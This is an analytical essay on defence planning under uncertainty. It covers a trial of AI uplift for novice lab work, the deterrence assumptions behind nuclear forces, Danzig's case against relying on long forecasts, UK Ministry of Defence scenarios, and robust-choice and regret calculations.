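In the best experiment so far, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from AI models, and found no clear effect. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, which is four people and five people respectively if the groups were about the same size.

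The trial had too few successes to show that AI made no difference. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a fifth to AI almost tripling it. They do suggest that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Brundage had expected AI to make biological attacks dramatically easier by the end of 2025, and the trial does not support his forecast.

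The models used in the trial are now out of date. The task time horizon of leading models grew about sixfold between April 2025 and February 2026, but nobody knows how much that improvement on software tasks would help someone handling cells and equipment. The trial also tested novices, so the results are weak evidence about people with some training. However, producing and delivering a weapon would involve further difficulties that the trial did not cover.

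A very small change in the chance of success could matter because many people might try. If 1,000 groups each had a 0.01% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 10% of the time. If AI raised each group's chance to 0.1%, that figure would rise to 63%. No trial with 153 people could detect such a change, so a reassuring result for the average novice is only weak evidence about the danger to a country.

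### The weakest and strongest assumptions

The table ranks the assumptions from weakest to strongest on the evidence available in October 2026. The ranking is a judgement, especially in the middle.

| Assumption | Present standing | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a network takes scarce experts | Weakest | Leading models fail repeatedly against realistic networks with active defenders |
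| Mobile missiles are safe in their peacetime bases | Weak against a surprise attack | Russia and China keep more launchers on patrol |
| A rival will not attack to stop an AI programme | Uncertain, because it depends on beliefs | A government threatens data centres, or rivals agree on limits |
| Only states can build weapons that kill huge numbers | Uncertain, because the evidence is old | A larger trial with current models finds a clear gain, or again finds none |
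| Submarines stay hidden in the open ocean | Strong until about the mid-2040s | A navy repeatedly tracks a quiet submarine for weeks in deep water |
| A major nuclear power could still retaliate somehow | Strongest | Submarine tracking, missile tracking and missile defence all improve greatly at once |

The last assumption is stronger than the one about submarines because a country can retaliate in several ways, and an attacker would have to stop them all. Even so, the Los Alamos researchers' concern about slow weapons programmes applies to each of them. A country that took ten years to repair one could end up relying on the others for longer than planned.

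Some of the most important evidence may stay secret, since a navy that learned to track submarines would want to hide that ability. But Stefanick expects Russia and China to install new sensors near their own coasts first, where the sensors are easier to maintain and can protect their submarines. American intelligence would then have a chance to study the sensors before either country could use them across an ocean.

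## Planning defence without relying on long forecasts

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, argues in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that armed forces should expect their long-term forecasts to be wrong and buy weapons accordingly. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported his work on the paper. He wants planners to keep forecasting, but also to ask what would happen to each programme if the forecast behind it failed.

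### Why the demand for forecasts never ends

In 1990, American defence planners did not expect the Soviet Union to break up, Japan's long boom to end, or American troops to spend years fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. Yet when Danzig wrote, US law still required the Pentagon to produce a 20-year forecast of the security environment every four years.

A good forecast creates demand for a more detailed one. If analysts tell a national security adviser that another country will probably build a nuclear weapon, the adviser will want to know when, how many it will build, how reliable the weapons will be and whether they will fit on a missile. The adviser will keep asking until the analysts reach a question they can't answer well. Officials also have a reason to sound certain, because admitting doubt weakens their case for funding.

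Danzig traces other habits to the Cold War. In the 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made a Soviet invasion of Western Europe the test for most investments. Officials assumed a force able to stop that invasion could handle anything smaller. The Soviet military was slow and fairly predictable, so planning around one scenario worked better then than it would against later opponents.

Spreading a system's cost over its lifetime also encourages long forecasts. Danzig cites an analysis of space programmes by Owen Brown and Paul Eremenko, who found that managers respond to rising costs by planning to keep each system longer. A $2 billion satellite, for example, costs $200 million a year over 10 years but $100 million a year over 20. This saves money only if the satellite is still useful in its second decade, which is harder to predict than the first.

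### Wrong war, right tank

Danzig thinks long-term predictions about security will keep failing because small events can have large effects. In the 2000 presidential election, a badly designed ballot in one Florida county led about 2,000 people to vote for Pat Buchanan when they meant to choose Al Gore. Those votes would have won Gore the state and the presidency. Danzig doubts that Gore would have invaded Iraq. If he is right, predicting the war before the election would have required predicting the design of a county ballot.

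He considers timing even harder to predict. Europeans had discussed the possibility of a great war for decades before 1914, but bond prices did not fall much in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Investors who knew a war would ruin them did not see that one was about to start.

These examples are about politics, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone can predict a new sensor or missile. Danzig warns readers not to remember Winston Churchill's successful predictions and forget his failures. But Danzig's own list doesn't count the forecasts that came true, and the record of technology forecasts is more mixed than his examples suggest.

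Even when designers understand the technology, a political surprise can make a good weapon unsuitable by changing where the army has to use it. Engineers designed the Abrams tank to fight Soviet tanks in central Germany, and it was excellent for that. In Iraq, it used too much fuel for the available supply lines and was vulnerable to roadside bombs. It is also too heavy for most bridges in the developing world.

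Roadside bombs caused 50 to 80% of American deaths in Iraq between the summer of 2005 and the spring of 2008. All the main types had appeared by 2005, yet the Pentagon did not act on a request for mine-resistant vehicles until late 2007. Some officials worried that the tall vehicles would tip over, and service leaders were reluctant to buy equipment for a kind of war they hoped would soon end. One participant defended the delay by asking who had a crystal ball in 2003, but O'Hanlon had predicted in 2000 that mine-resistant vehicles would be widely used, and by 2005 the problem was clear without a forecast. The delay is therefore better evidence that the Pentagon decides too slowly than that the need was unpredictable.

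### Weapons for unknown conditions

Danzig first recommends shortening the time between an idea and a finished weapon, so that planners have fewer years to predict. Private companies rarely spend more than two or three years developing a product, while the Pentagon takes decades to get from a concept to mass production. He also wants a second, much faster purchasing process for emergencies. In long programmes, he recommends that managers postpone choices such as software until they know more about how the weapon will be used.

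Factories could also be more flexible. Danzig describes a DARPA programme that showed it could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. But fast production doesn't remove other delays. In 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and trials then took most of the year.

He would also favour equipment that can do many jobs. The B-52 bomber is "essentially a flying box", and crews have used it for weapons and missions that its designers could not have imagined. The F-22 fighter is much harder to adapt because it was designed for a narrow purpose. But an F-22 can operate where enemy fighters would quickly shoot down a B-52, so a force made up only of adaptable aircraft might lose a battle that required specialised aircraft.

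Danzig's proposal for detecting biological attacks avoids this trade-off. In 2011, detectors tested the air for a short list of known pathogens, so an attacker could defeat them by altering a pathogen or making a new one. Danzig suggested regular blood tests for police officers and firefighters, which could reveal infections before symptoms appeared. Location records from their vehicles would then show where they had been exposed. Defenders would not need to predict which pathogen an attacker would use, because any of them would have to make people ill.

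Danzig also wants some deliberate variety in equipment. The US Army eventually bought a 40,000-pound mine-resistant vehicle for Iraq. The Marines wanted one closer to 16,000 pounds because their helicopters had to carry it. In Afghanistan, where mobility mattered more, the best choice might have been somewhere in between. A single joint design would have looked more efficient, but it would have given commanders fewer options when the fighting shifted to Afghanistan.

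His remaining recommendation, to build more equipment for short service, suits drones much better than submarines. A navy can replace a cheap drone every few years, but a missile submarine takes two decades to develop. Generous and colleagues also call for more agility, which has the same limit.

### Five futures to 2055

The British government publishes several possible futures for its planners to test their ideas against. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) starts from the premise that predicting the future is impossible. It identifies 22 trends and describes five ways the world might develop by 2055:

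- Climate change, pandemics and other shared dangers push states to cooperate.
- The United States and its allies preserve the current order.
- China leads a Eurasian bloc that grows into a new world order.
- Rivalry leads to a devastating regional war, and the world economy breaks apart.
- A series of small crises weakens governments, and companies, cities and criminal networks take over some of their roles.

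One of the 22 trends in the background to all five futures is that societies and economies will depend more on AI, but the summary edition does not mention AI in any of the futures themselves. They differ mainly in who holds power and whether states cooperate. A defence plan could therefore do well in all five and still fail because AI advanced much faster than the planners expected.

A different part of the government has tried to fill this gap. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaces a set the office first developed in 2023. The new scenarios range from AI progress slowing down to it taking off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A planner could pair each of these with each of the five world orders to get 25 futures. But the AI scenarios stop in 2030, before most weapons Britain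 starts developing now will enter service.

The UK Ministry of Defence has begun to use its five futures to guide decisions. *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) identifies conditions in each future that would matter to the armed forces. Conditions that appear in all five are "good bets", and those that appear in many are "probable bets". A third group covers unlikely conditions with very serious effects, for which the ministry can either prepare a contingency plan or knowingly accept the risk.

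This is a sensible way to rank priorities, but a condition might appear in all five futures only because the same people wrote them from the same list of trends. Agreement among the futures is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts.

### Critics of scenarios

Danzig describes the work of RAND researchers who value scenarios but object that choosing a few of them "to span a highly complex future is ultimately arbitrary". The way planners sort the scenarios can also bias their conclusions. The researchers therefore use software to generate hundreds, thousands or even millions of futures, including some that seem implausible. Danzig adds that scenarios help planners evaluate a strategy but do not supply one.

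Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, has commissioned stories about future technology to explore how inventions interact with politics and society. Stories can show effects that a list of technologies would leave out, but people tend to find a detailed story more believable even though each added detail makes it less likely. If a story depends on five independent events that each have a 70% chance of happening, the whole story has a 17% chance of coming true.

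A good story can also mix good and bad forecasts, as Ralph Peters's 1991 novel did. Readers at the time could not tell from the novel which ones to take seriously.

Planners rarely score scenarios against events, although the British futures come with signs to watch for. Those for the future led by China include a Russian victory in Ukraine and the renminbi becoming the world's leading currency. The signs have no dates, so one that has not appeared by 2035 might still appear later, and its absence proves little. *AI 2027* gave dates, so it could be checked later.

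### Watching for signposts

In 2010, the National Research Council proposed that the Pentagon replace occasional forecasts with a continuously updated system. Staff would collect evidence from experts, the public, patents, company accounts and other sources. They would look for signposts, which are events or measurements that suggest a particular future is becoming more likely.

The committee used cars as an example. If forecasters know how expensive petrol must become, and how cheap and powerful batteries must be, before drivers switch to a different kind of engine, they can track those numbers without guessing the year of the switch. A defence planner could do the same with the cost of an underwater drone or the distance at which sonar detects a quiet submarine.

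The Council also wants the system to preserve old forecasts so that people can compare them with what happened and improve their methods. It warns against relying only on established experts, since young researchers and entrepreneurs often create the technologies that cause surprises.

Collecting everything would not work. The committee calculated that looking for links between pairs of items in a set of one million could take a trillion computations, and that looking among groups of three could take a million times more. Someone therefore has to choose what to watch based on which threats seem plausible, so the system can still miss a threat that nobody imagined.

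More signposts also mean more false alarms. If analysts watched 200 signposts, each with a 2% chance of giving a false warning in a year, they would get about four false warnings each year. Commanders who had ignored several of these might ignore a real one too.

Even a correct warning helps only if there is time to respond. Ten years' notice that submarines are becoming easier to find would be enough for a navy that could deploy a replacement in eight years, but would leave a ten-year gap if the replacement took twenty.

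### Choosing without trusting the probabilities

Robust choice means picking an option that does tolerably well in every future considered, even if it is not the best in the most likely one. Suppose a country has to choose between a force of only missile submarines and a mixed force with fewer submarines and some missiles on trucks. The invented scores in the table show how well each force would deter an attack, with 100 the best possible.

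| Force | Submarines stay hidden (60% chance) | An opponent can track some (30%) | An opponent can track nearly all (10%) | Average, weighted by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines only | 100 | 60 | 0 | 78 |
| Mixed | 80 | 70 | 60 | 75 |

The submarine force does best in the most likely future and has the higher average score, but it fails completely in the least likely future, while the mixed force scores at least 60 in every future.

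Planners can also compare the options by regret, which is the difference between an option's score and the best score available in the same future. The submarine force has its largest regret, 60 points, if an opponent can track nearly all the boats. The mixed force has its largest regret, 20 points, if submarines stay hidden. A planner who wants to keep the largest regret as small as possible would choose the mixed force.

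This matters because the average depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. If the chance of the third future were 15% instead of 10%, and the other two stayed in the same proportion to each other, the mixed force would have the higher average. Few people could reliably tell whether the chance of losing nearly all submarine concealment is 10% or 15%.

The result also depends on which futures are on the list. Suppose the planner adds one in which submarines stay hidden but satellites can find the trucks, and the mixed force scores only 40. The mixed force's largest regret would then be 60, the same as the submarine force's. Robust choice reduces the need for accurate probabilities, but it doesn't account for futures the planner leaves out.

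### The cost of waiting

Suppose the country needs its new force for 40 years from 2046 and either option takes 20 years to build, so work has to start in 2026. If planners could wait until they knew for certain which future was coming, they would choose submarines in the first future and the mixed force in the other two, and their average score would rise from 78 to 87.

But if they started five years late, the country would have no new force for the first five of the 40 years. Counting those years as zero lowers the average to 76, which is worse than starting the submarine force immediately. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the answer comes within about four years. Keeping old weapons in service longer would reduce the loss, but real planners would learn much less from waiting than the example assumes.

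Danzig advises postponing only some decisions, which is more useful here than postponing all of them. A navy could start designing the hull, which takes longest, and choose the sensors and software years later. It could also order the first few boats and decide on the rest after seeing how detection improves. This costs more if the navy has to leave spare room for unknown equipment or ends up buying fewer boats than its shipyard was built to produce.

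### What flexibility costs

Funding a variety of programmes costs money even when the strategy works. Danzig wants the Pentagon to start more programmes than it can finish, compare them and cancel the weakest. If it spent $2 billion on each of three early designs and kept one, it would have spent $4 billion on designs it never used. He regards this as the price of protection against a wrong forecast, but an official who has to explain the cancellations may see it as waste.

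Flexibility could also weaken deterrence. An opponent can count finished submarines, but it may not believe that a country could quickly build something else in a crisis. Allies who depend on the force might see a postponed decision as a lack of commitment. Flexibility that comes from having several kinds of finished weapons, however, may strengthen deterrence.

Planning for several futures can also hide the forecasts that planners still make. *Global Strategic Trends* starts by rejecting prediction, then states flatly that global inequality and the world's population will continue to grow. The UK Ministry of Defence also considers China's position on Taiwan unlikely to change. Danzig's own proposal for blood tests relied on a forecast that the technology would be feasible within a decade. Such forecasts may be reasonable, but planners should give them dates and probabilities so that others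 can check them.

### Planning cycles and AI

In June 2026, British defence leaders promised to follow AI more closely. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), an open letter to staff, they wrote that AI capabilities now double every four months. At that rate, capabilities would grow eightfold between annual reviews and about 33,000-fold between reviews five years apart. Even with much slower growth, an assessment of AI could be out of date long before the next major defence review.

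The ministry promised a "rolling assessment" of rivals' AI and a similar briefing on the most advanced models. It also plans to study how AI affects deterrence. It has set up a taskforce to get AI tools to the front line faster, and says its investment plans "will need to be agile".

These promises bring the ministry closer to the continuous forecasting that the National Research Council proposed, but they don't create a new planning cycle. The letter sets no timetable for reviewing existing weapons programmes in light of AI progress and doesn't specify what evidence would lead the ministry to change or cancel one. Without such rules, officials could learn within weeks that AI had undermined a defence assumption and still spend years buying the weapon that depended on it.
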